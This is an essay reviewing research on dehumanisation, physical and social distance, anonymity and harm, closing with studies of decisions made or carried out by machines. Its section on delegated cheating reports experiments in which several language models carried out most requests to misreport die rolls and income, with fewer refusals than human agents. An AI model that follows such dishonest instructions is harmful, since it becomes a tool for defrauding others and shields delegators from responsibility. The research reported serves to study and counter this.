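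The man in the third experiment had no name, age or character, but nobody insulted him or compared him to an animal. This makes him more like a case number than the target of a slur.

Fincher and colleagues objected that a definition limited to ignoring minds leaves out other forms of dehumanisation that might well drive moral violence. Valdesolo, Graham and Rai (2018), in *Reply to Fincher et al*, answered that they had chosen a precise definition deliberately and that their critics did not dispute the findings. Both sides have a point, because the experiments provide evidence about inattention to minds, but much less about what happens when someone calls a group vermin.

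### Cruelty that needs a human victim

The philosopher Kate Manne makes the same objection as Appiah, that persecutors who humiliate their victims must know them to be human, and the psychologist Paul Bloom made a similar argument in *The New Yorker* in 2017. Torturers also make prisoners watch one another suffer, which would be pointless if they thought the prisoners were like rats. As Rai and colleagues report, Manne discusses Elliot Rodger, who carried out a mass shooting in Isla Vista, California, in 2014 and said he was punishing women for ignoring him. He knew that women could think, love and choose, and their choices enraged him.

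Over builds on this argument by pointing out that Nazi propaganda called Jews parasites and worms, but often in the same text also called them swindlers, traitors and deadly foes, which are words for people. A reputation for cunning or spite can put a group in greater danger, because it makes the group look like a threat that others must destroy. Nor does being seen as lacking human qualities always expose someone to harm. Parents love their babies without thinking of them as refined or rational, and people cherish their dogs.

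Over also challenges how dehumanisation is measured. Haslam identified the traits that make up humanness partly by asking people what separates humans from other species. She suggests asking instead what separates humans from angels. The answers would probably include greed, jealousy and laziness, which many people readily attribute to groups they dislike. If the usual lists of human traits are mostly pleasant, apparent evidence of dehumanisation may show only that people think better of their own group.

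Defenders of the research accused Over of attacking a straw man. In *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021) say that dehumanisation is a matter of degree. People see some others as lesser humans, not literally as animals, so a few human-sounding insults in a piece of propaganda don't show that its targets weren't dehumanised. They think that calling someone "spiteful" is more a judgement that the person is bad than a recognition that they are human, and they report that measures of dehumanisation and dislike are only moderately correlated. They also say that research on dehumanisation rarely draws conclusions about what causes harm, and that some of it examines how people justify harm afterwards. They therefore defend the claim that people dehumanise others, but give up much of the claim that this leads to harm.

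In *Commentary on Over (2020)*, Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2020) think that most of Over's challenges refute only an extreme view that nobody holds, in which victims seem identical to animals and dehumanisation explains every atrocity. They also object that Manne's point is almost impossible to disprove if even calling people rats counts as evidence that the speaker sees them as human. But they accept that researchers have assumed, without testing it, that perceiving a human-like mind is what makes people care about someone morally. They propose treating "human" as a category with better and worse examples, in which a person can be typical in one respect, such as intelligence, but not in another, such as conscience.

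David Livingstone Smith accepts Manne's evidence but draws a different conclusion from it. In *Real Dehumanization* (2025), he argues that dehumanisers see their victims as wholly human and wholly subhuman at once. They perceive a person, but people in authority tell them that the victim is not one. The contradiction makes the victims seem monstrous, just as a werewolf is more horrible than a wolf. In Philosophy Talk's *Human, Subhuman, or Both?*, Smith quotes a woman who took part in a deadly attack on Roma in Romania in 1993. She told a reporter that the Roma were "not really people", and almost immediately called them criminals.

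Smith's reply explains why propaganda mixes metaphors, but a theory that expects people to describe victims as both human and subhuman is hard to test. The theory also does little to explain ordinary institutions. Smith denies that dehumanisation can be a mere oversight, and in *Dehumanisation paves the way for the very worst things…* he replies to Over (2021) that racism and sexism usually do not involve dehumanisation.

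In her rejoinder, *Falsifying the dehumanisation hypothesis*, Over (2020) asks the hypothesis's defenders what evidence would prove them wrong. She argues that seeing a group as less than human is neither necessary nor sufficient for harming it. That is true, but dehumanisation could still be a cause of harm, just as smoking causes lung cancer without being necessary or sufficient for it. Her other points are more damaging. Haslam himself co-wrote a chapter called "How dehumanization promotes harm", so she did not invent the causal claim. And if dehumanisation is only an excuse people offer afterwards, it cannot explain why they did the harm.

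### Newer tests

Over also suggested adding unpleasant human traits to the usual lists, and her group has since done so. *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* (Brennan, Enock and Over, 2024) reports six preregistered studies. The researchers first reproduced an older result. A hundred people read about violent criminals, and the less refined, rational, moral and civilised they thought the criminals were, the harsher the punishment they wanted. These ratings accounted for about 27% of the variation in harshness.

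Brennan and colleagues then asked 130 other people about the same crimes. Half rated the criminals on pleasant human traits and half on unpleasant ones, such as being arrogant, bitter or spiteful. People who saw more unpleasant traits in the criminals wanted harsher punishment, and the overall link between humanness and punishment disappeared. The same happened with thieves. If denying people human traits led to harsher punishment, crediting them with any human trait should have led to milder punishment.

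In the last two studies, people judged prisoners' requests for parole on a scale from 0 to 100. Prisoners with pleasant traits averaged about 80 and those with unpleasant traits about 39. Prisoners described as corrupt, controlling, arrogant and bitter, all distinctively human failings, did much worse (28 points) than those described as stupid and unrefined (50 points). Mechanistic dehumanisation was no better an explanation. On average, scores did not differ significantly between prisoners with distinctively human traits and those with traits that a robot could share, such as being calm or cold.

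These results are strong evidence against the idea that denying people human traits leads to harsher punishment. They do not apply to harm done for gain, because respondents presumably thought that the criminals deserved some punishment. Rai and colleagues would also expect dehumanisation to make no difference when people think punishment is deserved.

Vaes and colleagues have moved away from lists of traits. Their 2026 review describes four experiments that recorded electrical activity in the brain while people looked at human faces and, occasionally, doll-like ones. An early response, about 170 milliseconds after a face appeared, differed between doll-like and human faces whichever group the faces belonged to. In three of the four experiments, a later response differed less between the two when the faces belonged to a group other than the viewer's own. Vaes and colleagues infer that people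 first detect a mind and then judge how much of one is there. If so, it isn't paradoxical for people to deny a humanity they have already noticed.

This is some of the better evidence for the first step, because brain responses to faces do not depend on which adjectives people choose. However, people may simply look less carefully at faces from other groups, and the experiments did not measure harm. It is also unclear whether all the methods measure the same thing. Vaes and colleagues say that different measures point to the same groups, but *No Evidence of Infrahumanization or Trait-Based Dehumanization in Children's Evaluation* describes correlations ranging from none to moderate between measures.

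### Harm without ill will

The claim that dehumanisation leads to harm is poorly supported as a general explanation of cruelty. People who hate a group often see its members as highly capable of thought and feeling, and the insults that go with hatred seem to work largely by making the group look bad. A narrower claim has held up better, which is that people who stand to gain from something that hurts others accept it more easily if they give little thought to what those others think and feel. The evidence for this is limited, mainly surveys and one modest experiment with hypothetical choices, but nothing in the debate with Over refutes the claim.

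The narrower claim also matters more for institutions, because an agency rarely wants to hurt the people whose cases it handles. If the agency in the invented example stopped the payments of the 495 eligible people it had flagged, their hardship was a known side effect of catching the ineligible ones. This fits Rai and colleagues' definition of instrumental harm. Such harm can happen when people simply don't think much about the 495, even if nobody uses slurs or believes that they are subhuman. The indifference of outsiders matters too. Rai and colleagues suggest that the Nazis' comparison of Jews to rats may have done more to reduce the German public's sympathy for Jews than to increase the officials' hatred.

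Benefit fraud can also provoke moral anger. A voter who thinks claimants are cheats already sees them as people who plan and scheme, and he wants them to suffer for it. Reminding him that they have minds may therefore do no good, and Over warns that such appeals could backfire by drawing attention to a group's supposed bad motives. It would help him more to learn how many of the people flagged had done nothing wrong. But if an official has never thought about the claimants, a name and a few details might change what she is willing to do.

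Moral disengagement is a way of suppressing one's reluctance to do harm. Even an indifferent official may have some of that reluctance, but a scoring formula has none. It flags every claimant above the threshold in the same way, so any hesitation has to come from the people who set the threshold and act on the flags.

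## How distance and anonymity change what people do to others

Whether the people who set a threshold or act on a flag feel any hesitation may depend on how close they are to the person they affect. Writers who blame "distance" for cruelty often run five different things together:

- *Physical distance*: how many metres or miles lie between the actor and the victim.
- *A victim out of sight and hearing*: the actor gets no direct sign of the harm. A wall can do this at two metres, and a video call can undo it across an ocean.
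- *An anonymous actor*: victims and onlookers cannot tell who did it.
- *An anonymous victim*: the actor knows nothing that sets the victim apart from anyone else.
- *An intermediary*: another person or a device carries out the act.

The five factors can occur separately. A masked burglar in his victim's bedroom is anonymous but physically close. A judge may watch a defendant's face for a week and then leave prison staff to lock him up. Few experiments change only one factor at a time, so many of the results are hard to interpret.

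### Moving the victim closer

The best-known evidence comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale in 1961 and 1962. A volunteer tested a "learner" on pairs of words and gave him an electric shock for every mistake, rising in steps of 15 volts to 450. The learner was an actor, and the shocks were fake. If the volunteer hesitated, an experimenter told him to go on. Milgram ran more than twenty variations, mostly with 40 people each, and *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined the results. Except where noted in the table, the learner sat in the next room and the volunteer could hear him.

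| Arrangement | Volunteers who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner does not cry out | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Learner cries out | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Volunteer holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Volunteer reads the words, someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Experimenter leaves and can be phoned | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
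| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Volunteer chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

In the version of the experiment that Milgram describes in *The Perils of Obedience*, the learner grunted at 75 volts, demanded his release at 150 and screamed at 285, yet about as many volunteers continued to the final shock as when he never cried out. Even the "silent" learner showed some distress, though, by pounding on the wall after 300 volts, according to W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *Obedience to Authority*.

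In Milgram's obedience experiments, fewer participants obeyed when the learner sat in the same room. This could be because he was nearer, because they could see him, or because he knew who was hurting him. When participants had to hold his hand on the shock plate, the act itself also changed, from flicking a switch to using physical force.

With 40 people in each group, the fall from 25 to 16 is only borderline evidence. Haslam and colleagues therefore pooled 21 of the variations, covering 740 people, and found that volunteers who were closer to the learner obeyed less, even after allowing for thirteen other features of the experiments.

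A newer experiment by Dariusz Doliński and Tomasz Grzyb provides better evidence than Milgram's because they randomly assigned 160 people to four seating plans, while Milgram ran his variations one after another. Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024) reports that the researchers stopped at the tenth switch, 150 volts, for ethical reasons. Fewer people obeyed every instruction when the learner was in the room (57 of 80) than when he was elsewhere (70 of 80), though most obeyed in both cases.

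Distance from the person giving the orders matters too. In the new experiment, people obeyed most when the experimenter was in the room and the learner was behind a wall. Doliński and Grzyb think that volunteers don't want to let down either man, and that the nearer one has more influence. Milgram's own result fits this, since few volunteers continued to the end after the experimenter left them a phone number and went away.

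When Milgram let volunteers choose the shock level themselves, the average was below 60 volts, less than the level at which the learner first grunted. The learner was just as far away as in the standard experiment. Being in another room seems to have made it harder for people to resist someone pressing them to hurt him, but it did not make them want to hurt him.

### What Milgram's records have changed

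Some of Milgram's volunteers suspected that the shocks were fake. Gina Perry and colleagues, in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, drew on an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant and reported that in 18 of 23 variations, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than people who did not. Dolan (2019), in *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims*, reports that believers were two and a half times as likely to defy the experimenter. The British Psychological Society reports that in interviews recorded straight after the sessions, 72% of the obedient volunteers said the learner had not really been harmed.

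Milgram had seen his assistant's analysis and dismissed it, because people who have just done something shameful have a reason to say they never believed in the shocks. The figures are also less damaging than they first appear. Smeulers (2020), in *Milgram Revisited*, reports that 56.1% of volunteers fully believed in the shocks and another 24.0% thought them probably real, while only 2.4% were sure they were not. She calculates that almost half the volunteers would still count as obedient if the serious doubters were left out. In Scientific American's *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris find very similar levels of belief among obedient and defiant volunteers, and count 20 replications around the world. The two camps disagree about the same questionnaires, but there is evidence of obedience on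 either reading.

Participants' doubts about whether the shocks were real complicate the findings on distance. It is easier to suspect a trick when the screams come through a wall than when a man is writhing in the next chair. Some of the effect of proximity may therefore come from participants being more convinced that the shocks were real. Outside the laboratory, an official who never sees a claimant could similarly find it easier to tell herself that the woman will manage, which Bandura called distortion of consequences.

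The experimenter also departed from his script. Drawing on Perry's research, Smeulers reports that the experimenter invented new ways of pressing people to continue and tried 26 times with one woman. Perry thinks this often amounted to bullying. But according to Medical Xpress (2021), the psychologist David Kaposi studied 140 sessions and found almost no aggressive coercion, and volunteers tended to walk out when the experimenter did argue. Perry heard more pressure in the later variations than in the early ones. The four variations that brought the learner closer in steps came first, so they are safer to compare with one another than with the later ones.

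*Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes Kaposi and David Sumeghy's analysis of 136 recordings. Each shock was part of a five-step routine, which included reading out a question and announcing the voltage. Volunteers who obeyed to the end broke the routine in 48.4% of their shock sequences, compared with 30.6% for those who eventually refused. Most often, the obedient volunteers broke it by reading the next question over the learner's screams, which they could hear through the wall, so he could not have heard the question and was bound to get another shock. They may have been panicking or hurrying to get it over with, but the recordings don't show which.

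### Leaving the act to someone else

Among the variations that Haslam and colleagues pooled, obedience was highest when the volunteer only read out the words and another man, secretly working for Milgram, pressed the switch. Only three of the 40 volunteers refused to go on. None of the ten textbooks that Haslam and colleagues checked mentions this result.

One explanation is that people feel less responsible for harm that someone else delivers. The volunteer may also have been influenced by a companion who obeyed without complaint, or have thought that the shocks would continue if he left. Another of Milgram's variations gives limited evidence about the companion's influence. When two companions urged the volunteer to obey but he still had to press the switch himself, 29 of 40 went to the end. That is only slightly more than the usual 25, so encouragement from companions probably does not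 fully explain why 37 continued when someone else pressed it. The assistant's role itself seems to matter, though the evidence is one group of 40 people in 1962.

### When nobody knows who did it

In 1969 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo proposed that anonymity makes people lose their usual self-restraint, a state called deindividuation. He had groups of female students give what they thought were electric shocks to another woman. Some wore hoods and baggy laboratory coats, and nobody used their names, while others wore name tags and their own clothes. The hooded women held the switch down about twice as long.

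When Zimbardo repeated the experiment with Belgian soldiers, the hooded men gave shorter shocks than the others. He suggested that soldiers in uniform were already submerged in their group, and that the hoods made them feel isolated and self-conscious. That may be right, but then the same hood can have opposite effects, and the theory needs a way to predict which effect it will have.

A hood hides the wearer's identity, but it also has associations of its own, since executioners and members of the Ku Klux Klan wear hoods. In 1979, Robert Johnson and Leslie Downing tested the effects of costume and anonymity separately. They dressed 60 female students in either robes that resembled the Klan's or nurses' uniforms, and kept half of them anonymous. Each woman could raise or lower the shock that a stranger would get. Anonymous women in nurses' uniforms lowered the shocks more than identifiable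 ones did. Anonymous women in robes chose slightly stronger shocks than identifiable ones, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Tom Postmes and Russell Spears reviewed 60 studies of deindividuation in 1998 and found little support for the idea that anonymous people lose their self-restraint. People in anonymous groups tended to do what those around them seemed to think was appropriate in that situation. On this view, a person who stops thinking of herself as an individual starts thinking of herself as a member of the group, so how she behaves depends on the group.

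The nurses fit this explanation well, but someone has to judge what the local norm was in each old experiment, and a flexible enough judgement could explain almost any result. Anonymity can also lead to harm simply because nobody can punish a person they cannot identify. This requires no change in the person's state of mind, only a wish to do something others would object to.

### When nobody knows who the victim is

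The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more help to one described individual than to people presented as a number. In experiments, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic let people donate up to five dollars to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, gave about twice as much as those who read statistics about millions of people.

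*Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026), which found the same effect in many language models, summarises the follow-up research. When Small and her colleagues told people about the effect before asking them to donate, they gave less to Rokia but no more to the statistical victims. Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov found that identifying the victims increased donations for a single child but not for a group of eight. *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (Lee-Robbins and Adar, 2026) describes another experiment, in which people gave less when they saw Rokia with a second child, Moussa, than when they saw her alone.

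The effect looks much smaller in the research as a whole. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found a Cohen's *d* of 0.10 for a single victim and roughly zero for groups. A *d* of 0.10 means that about 53% of the time, someone who has read about an individual will give more than someone who has read statistics, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Maximilian Maier and colleagues then ran a large replication, with their method registered in advance, and found no effect. A reanalysis of the older studies also suggested that journals had published studies that found the effect and left out some that didn't.

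Maier and colleagues asked about hypothetical donations, and people may respond differently when they can give real money. Lee-Robbins and Adar let participants give real money after watching videos about a humanitarian crisis. Photographs and stories of individuals raised the most, data alone raised less, and a mixture of stories and data raised the least. Focusing on individuals may therefore increase donations in some settings, but the effect is too small and unreliable to support the common claim that people are moved by faces and indifferent to numbers.

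Withholding help is also different from doing harm, and there is less evidence on harm. Rai and colleagues asked people to imagine breaking a man's thumb for money, and found them somewhat more willing when he was nameless than when he was called John. In Milgram's experiment with friends and relatives, only 3 of 20 volunteers continued to the highest shock, a much smaller share than usual. According to *Stanley Milgram's Obedience to Authority "Relationship" Condition*, the pairs had known each other for at least two years. Closeness may not be the only reason so many refused, because they would also have had to face the other person afterwards.

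*Harming Many People is Easier than Harming One* (Arithmetic of Compassion, 2022) describes the "Big Robber" game, an experiment with 640 participants and real money. Those who played the robber could take the earnings of a group of 16 others. More than half took as much as they could, and hardly anyone took nothing. The same people were as generous as usual when they dealt with one other person. This looks like indifference to a crowd, though greed may explain some of it, because robbing 16 people pays far more than robbing one.

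Across five studies, Danielson et al. (2024) found that people tend to assume that an unknown bystander in a combat zone is an enemy, which makes them less concerned about killing him. Staff in a fraud department might similarly assume that someone they know only as a flagged case is a fraudster. Showing them the person would not necessarily help. Lee-Robbins and Adar cite evidence that showing individuals can reduce support when the public blames people for their own problem, as with obesity.

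### Killing from far away

Drone warfare has made the effect of physical distance on killing a practical question. Abraham Rutchick and colleagues (2017) studied it with ladybirds, which most people are reluctant to kill. According to Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier*, 317 students tested a machine that appeared to grind the insects up but killed none of them. Each student had ten ladybirds in plastic capsules and was told to kill at least two. Some sat beside the machine, while others operated it from another room and watched by video.

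The students who worked remotely killed more, but whether they thought the machine was nearby or on the other side of the country made no significant difference. This suggests that being absent, rather than physical distance, led them to kill more. CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017) adds that students who killed more reported fewer negative feelings about it. They may have got used to killing or minded it less from the start.

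Research on helping suggests the same. In *On having very long arms*, Nagel and Waldmann found that people feel a stronger duty to help when their means of helping are near the victim, even if they themselves are far away.

Drone crews separate distance from sight more sharply than any laboratory experiment has. A crew may sit thousands of miles from a man, watch him for days with his family, kill him and then study the wreckage on a screen. Studies of these crews suggest that distance alone does not protect people from being troubled by what they do. In 2014 Wayne Chappelle and colleagues reported that about 4% of more than a thousand American drone operators had symptoms severe enough to suggest post-traumatic stress disorder. That is lower than the 10 to 18% usually found among troops returning from the battlefield, but the drone operators were never in danger. A year earlier, Jean Otto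 and Bryant Webber had found that drone pilots received mental health diagnoses at about the same rate as pilots who flew in a cockpit.

These figures are compatible with the ladybird experiment because they measure distress after a killing, while Rutchick and colleagues measured willingness beforehand. A crew could fire readily and suffer for it later. Long shifts and night work may also explain some of the distress. The two kinds of evidence do not settle how far a camera undoes the effect of distance. The remote students also watched their victims on a screen, and they still killed more insects than the students in the room did. But they looked at insects in capsules for a few minutes, which is very different from watching a man play with his children.

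### The distances in an automated decision

Officials refused claims by post long before they had computers, so the *physical distance* between the office and the woman whose benefit stopped after a flag is not new. The ladybird experiment also gives little reason to think that an office in her own town would treat her better, unless someone there met her.

Whether she is out of sight and hearing depends on how the agency works. Software lets the agency stop her payment without an interview, but the agency can still arrange one. Milgram's results suggest that the kind of contact matters. A recorded complaint that reaches an official under pressure to clear cases may have no more effect than the cries through the wall did, while a meeting might have somewhat more.

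The official is an *anonymous actor* to the claimant, because the letter she receives may carry only the agency's name. But the official's managers can usually see who handled which case. If Postmes and Spears are right, staff whom claimants cannot identify will follow the norms of their office rather than become cruel just because they are anonymous. How they treat claimants then depends largely on whether colleagues admire the person who recovers the most money or the one who notices a wrongly stopped payment.

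She is also an *anonymous victim*, above all to the manager who sets the threshold. When he chooses it, nobody can tell him the names of the 495 eligible people, because the system has not yet flagged them. The official who later handles her case knows her name and could read her file, but the score makes it easier to skip it. Research on identifiable victims suggests that adding her photograph to the screen would change little.

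The *intermediary* is the only one of the five that automation always creates. The manager sets a rule, the software applies it, and nobody has to decide to stop this particular woman's payment. Milgram's assistants are the nearest comparison, but they sat in the room while another man pressed the switch, and that man could in principle have refused. The manager may never learn that the woman's payment stopped.

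## What happens between people when a machine makes the decision

A scoring program can't refuse, unlike the man who pressed the switch for Milgram's volunteers. Even a language model may comply more readily than a human assistant, so people may get a machine to do things they would hesitate to do themselves. Using a machine could also affect how angry outsiders become about an unjust decision, and how the decision feels to the person who receives it.

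### Leaving the cheating to a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied delegators with a game that rewards lying. Participants saw ten rolls of a die, reported each result and earned one cent per dot reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest player earned 35 cents and a player who reported ten sixes earned 60. Cheating in this game predicts fare-dodging and deceptive selling in real life, even though the sums are small.

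In the first experiment, some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which each group instructed in a different way.

| Who reported the rolls | What an honest participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported every roll correctly | about 95% |
| A program following explicit rules | Told it to report a 1 as a 1, a 2 as a 2 and so on | about 75% |
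| A program trained on examples | Chose examples in which every report was true | about 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a dial to "maximize accuracy", at the opposite end from "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second experiment with 801 participants, one group again reported the rolls themselves, but everyone else could choose whether to delegate. About half of them delegated, and those who did were roughly as honest as the people who had to delegate in the first experiment.

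Köbis and colleagues think people want to see themselves as honest. Someone who writes a rule to report every 1 as a 6 has spelled out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the program. But explicit rules also reduced honesty, by about 20 percentage points, which the researchers had not expected. Delegating the reporting seems to matter even when the instructions are clear.

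The figure of 15% is close to what chance would produce. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have seemed honest about 14% of the time. The researchers found the same pattern when they compared the numbers people reported and when they relabelled the dial, but careless settings could have affected those results too.

People can instruct a language model in ordinary words, as they would a human assistant, which makes the two easier to compare. In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both. Another 975 people acted as the human agents and earned a bonus for following the instructions. People asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, and the study found no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans.

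The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that human agents obeyed 42% of requests to cheat as much as possible. Among the language models, GPT-4 obeyed 93%, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 98%, and Llama 3.3 79%. The gap remained when the researchers gave each kind of agent the instructions written for the other.

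The fourth study used a tax task instead of a die roll. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, 35% of which went to the Red Cross. This time they wanted slightly more cheating from machines: on average, they intended mach
agents to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents 85.0%. When told to declare nothing, human agents fully complied in 26% of cases and GPT-4 in 61%.

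Yet GPT-4 refused outright as often as the human agents did, and both declared the whole income in 35% of these cases. Many of the humans compromised by declaring part of it, but GPT-4 rarely did.

Köbis and colleagues also tried to make the models refuse to cheat by adding one of three messages. The first was a general reminder about fairness and integrity, the second said that misreporting was dishonest, and the third flatly prohibited it. They placed each message either in the model's general instructions or at the end of the user's request. In the die game, only the prohibition at the end of the request stopped all four models from cheating most of the time. GPT-4, the oldest of the four, responded well to every message. A delegator who wants to cheat is unlikely to add the prohibition, so whoever runs the system would have to foresee each kind of cheating and add the prohibition automatically.

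Developers have since replaced all four models, so these rates are a poor guide to how current models behave. The results of the first two experiments do not depend on how advanced AI is, because those experiments used very simple programs.

The die-roll and tax experiments show how a vague instruction can help people get a result without having to ask for it. A minister who orders an agency to recover as much money as possible does not have to say "stop the payments of people who are entitled to them". Philosophers call it agency laundering when an organisation uses a machine in this way to escape responsibility. Cheating on a die roll is not dehumanisation, though. It has no obvious victim, and the loser in the tax game was a charity. People who turn a dial towards profit for a few cents might be more careful if they knew that a particular woman would lose her rent money.

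### Colleagues and service workers

Automated management may also affect how workers treat each other. In *Deployment of algorithms in management tasks reduces prosocial motivation*, Granulo and Caprioli (2024) report five preregistered studies with 3,153 participants. They found that people managed by algorithms were less motivated to help others, and traced this to a greater tendency to objectify other people.

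The TUM School of Management's *The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (2024) describes the field experiment in more detail. About 1,000 gig workers wrote advertising slogans for a German van-rental company. An algorithm guided and evaluated half of them, and a person did the same for the rest. Afterwards the researchers invited everyone to give other workers advice on writing slogans. The workers managed by the algorithm offered roughly 20% less advice, and the advice was worse, although their slogans were about as good.

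This is some of the most realistic evidence in the field, since the workers were doing a paid job and the researchers measured what they did. But it concerns people managed by a machine, so it does not show that managers who delegate to a machine come to see their staff as objects. Giving less advice is also only mildly unhelpful, and workers may have had other reasons for it, such as feeling less loyal to a company that had not assigned a person to read their work.

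In another study, people read about a workplace where a manager used an algorithm. They became less willing to help others if the algorithm evaluated performance, but not if it planned schedules. Involving a human manager did not remove the effect. Regular contact between workers seemed to protect against it, but that finding comes from a survey, and workplaces with more contact may differ in other ways.

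Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, argue that people who credit a machine with feelings start to put machines and humans in the same category, so their opinion of the machine rises and their opinion of humans falls slightly towards it.

In the first of the five main studies, 195 people watched a video of a robot either dancing or running an obstacle course. They then said whether they would support replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing workers in tiny capsules and tracking their movements with wristbands. Support was low in both groups but somewhat higher among those who had seen the robot dance, averaging 3.04 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.64.

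In a later study, participants read an article saying either that AI could understand and respond to emotions remarkably well or that it was still bad at this. They then rated how human an ordinary person was on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating was 78 in the first group and 83 in the second. Next, they read about harsh working conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose whether to have a chance of winning an Amazon or a Costco gift card. About 65% of the first group chose Amazon, compared with 52% of the second.

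The gift-card result is weak evidence of dehumanisation, because an article praising AI could also make a technology company more appealing. The other effects were mostly small, though the researchers registered all the studies in advance. One experiment supports their explanation in particular. When Kim and McGill added that the robot could see infrared light and X-rays, the effect reversed, and people who had watched it dance saw others as *more* human than those who had watched it run. Seeing a machine that was obviously unlike a person seems to have reminded them what people were like.

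In the laboratory, a virtual therapist made people see others as less human, but a program that was good at medical diagnosis and had no emotional skills did not. If this holds elsewhere, a benefits agency's scoring formula is unlikely to lower anyone's regard for its staff. A sympathetic chatbot that answers claimants' questions might, especially if it then passes a frustrated claimant to a human employee.

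### Onlookers

Public anger can force an organisation to correct an injustice, but people may be less angry if a machine causes it. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues call this the algorithmic outrage deficit.

The researchers based their scenarios on a hiring tool that Amazon developed and then scrapped, which marked down applications containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". In one study, 770 people read about a technology company that hired almost no women because of how it screened applications. Some read that a human recruiter had consistently given women lower ratings, and others that an algorithm had. On a scale from 0 to 100, their outrage averaged 73 for the recruiter and 61 for the algorithm (Cohen's *d* = 0.42). The first 240 participants had not shown a clear difference, so the researchers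 recruited more, which makes a chance result somewhat more likely. But the effect also appeared in five further experiments. It was smallest in the largest of these, with about 1,500 people in Britain (*d* = 0.26).

People were less angry with the algorithm mainly because they thought it less prejudiced. Bigman and colleagues tested this by changing what people knew about the programmers. An algorithm from a company with a reputation for treating women badly caused as much outrage as the human recruiter, while one from a company founded by women that paid everyone equally caused much less.

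Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, those who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI showed the largest gap between their anger at a human and their lesser anger at an algorithm. An organisation might expect these employees to notice a biased system and object to it.

The deficit may not protect the organisation. In another experiment, Bigman and colleagues measured outrage at the company before and after participants learned of the discrimination.

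| Outrage at the company, 0 to 100 | Human recruiter | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning of the discrimination | 11.4 | 23.6 |
| After learning of it | 60.2 | 64.5 |

The news made people angrier whether or not an algorithm was responsible. Their anger rose less when one was, but they had started out angrier at the company for using it, so they ended up about equally angry at both companies. In other experiments, however, people thought the company with the algorithm deserved slightly less blame, and were less likely to hold it legally liable. They also gave it less credit when its algorithm *increased* the number of women it hired.

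Being less angry at a machine than at a person is not obviously a mistake. If sexism is an attitude, a program without attitudes is not sexist, so people angry about sexism have less to be angry about. On a treatment account of dehumanisation, however, the rejected women suffered the same wrong whether a person or an algorithm rejected them, and an algorithm can repeat that wrong across thousands of applications. If the public objects only when it can identify a bigot, it will overlook a lot of harm that nobody intended.

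When an algorithm discriminates against people's own group, their reactions may depend on how the discrimination came about. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti (2026), in *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, asked Black Americans and women about companies whose algorithms had discriminated against their group. Black participants rated a car insurer lower when its algorithm had used a proxy (a characteristic that tends to go along with race) than when it had discriminated for some other reason, with averages of 1.8 and 2.3 on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to recommend a hospital if its face-recognition system had learned from unrepresentative data. But women were more forgiving of a university whose algorithm had relied on accurate statistics about women in general.

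Sarial-Abi and Giannetti conclude that people react more strongly when an algorithm seems to sort people into social groups as a prejudiced human would. This fits the experiment with the programmers, where people also reacted more harshly when they sensed human bias behind the result. None of the experiments included a human decision-maker, so they cannot show that the outrage deficit disappears or reverses among those affected. The forgiving reaction to statistics is also worrying, because accurate statistics about women may reflect the effects of earlier discrimination.

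### On the receiving end

In an early experiment, published in 2018, Min Kyung Lee had people read about decisions at work that either a manager or an algorithm had made. They considered the two equally fair at assigning tasks and planning shifts. For hiring and evaluating staff, they thought the algorithm was less fair, trusted it less and felt worse about the decision. Granulo and Caprioli later found much the same difference, so people seem to object more to a machine evaluating them than to one scheduling their work.

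In 2020, David Newman, Nathanael Fast and Derek Harmon found that people judged an algorithm's decisions to be less fair than identical decisions by a human. They also found that people thought an algorithm would reduce them to numbers, ignoring their circumstances and qualities that are hard to measure, and suggested this as the reason. One of their experiments took place in a large organisation and involved more than 1,600 people.

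In 2019, Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge found a similar concern about medicine. Patients were reluctant to rely on AI because they thought it would neglect what was unique about them. The reluctance was stronger in people who considered themselves unusual, and it disappeared when the AI only advised a human doctor or the researchers described its care as personalised.

These worries are partly justified, since a scoring formula treats everyone with the same features alike. But an official using a points rubric does the same, and people may be comparing the algorithm with an ideal human who reads every file carefully.

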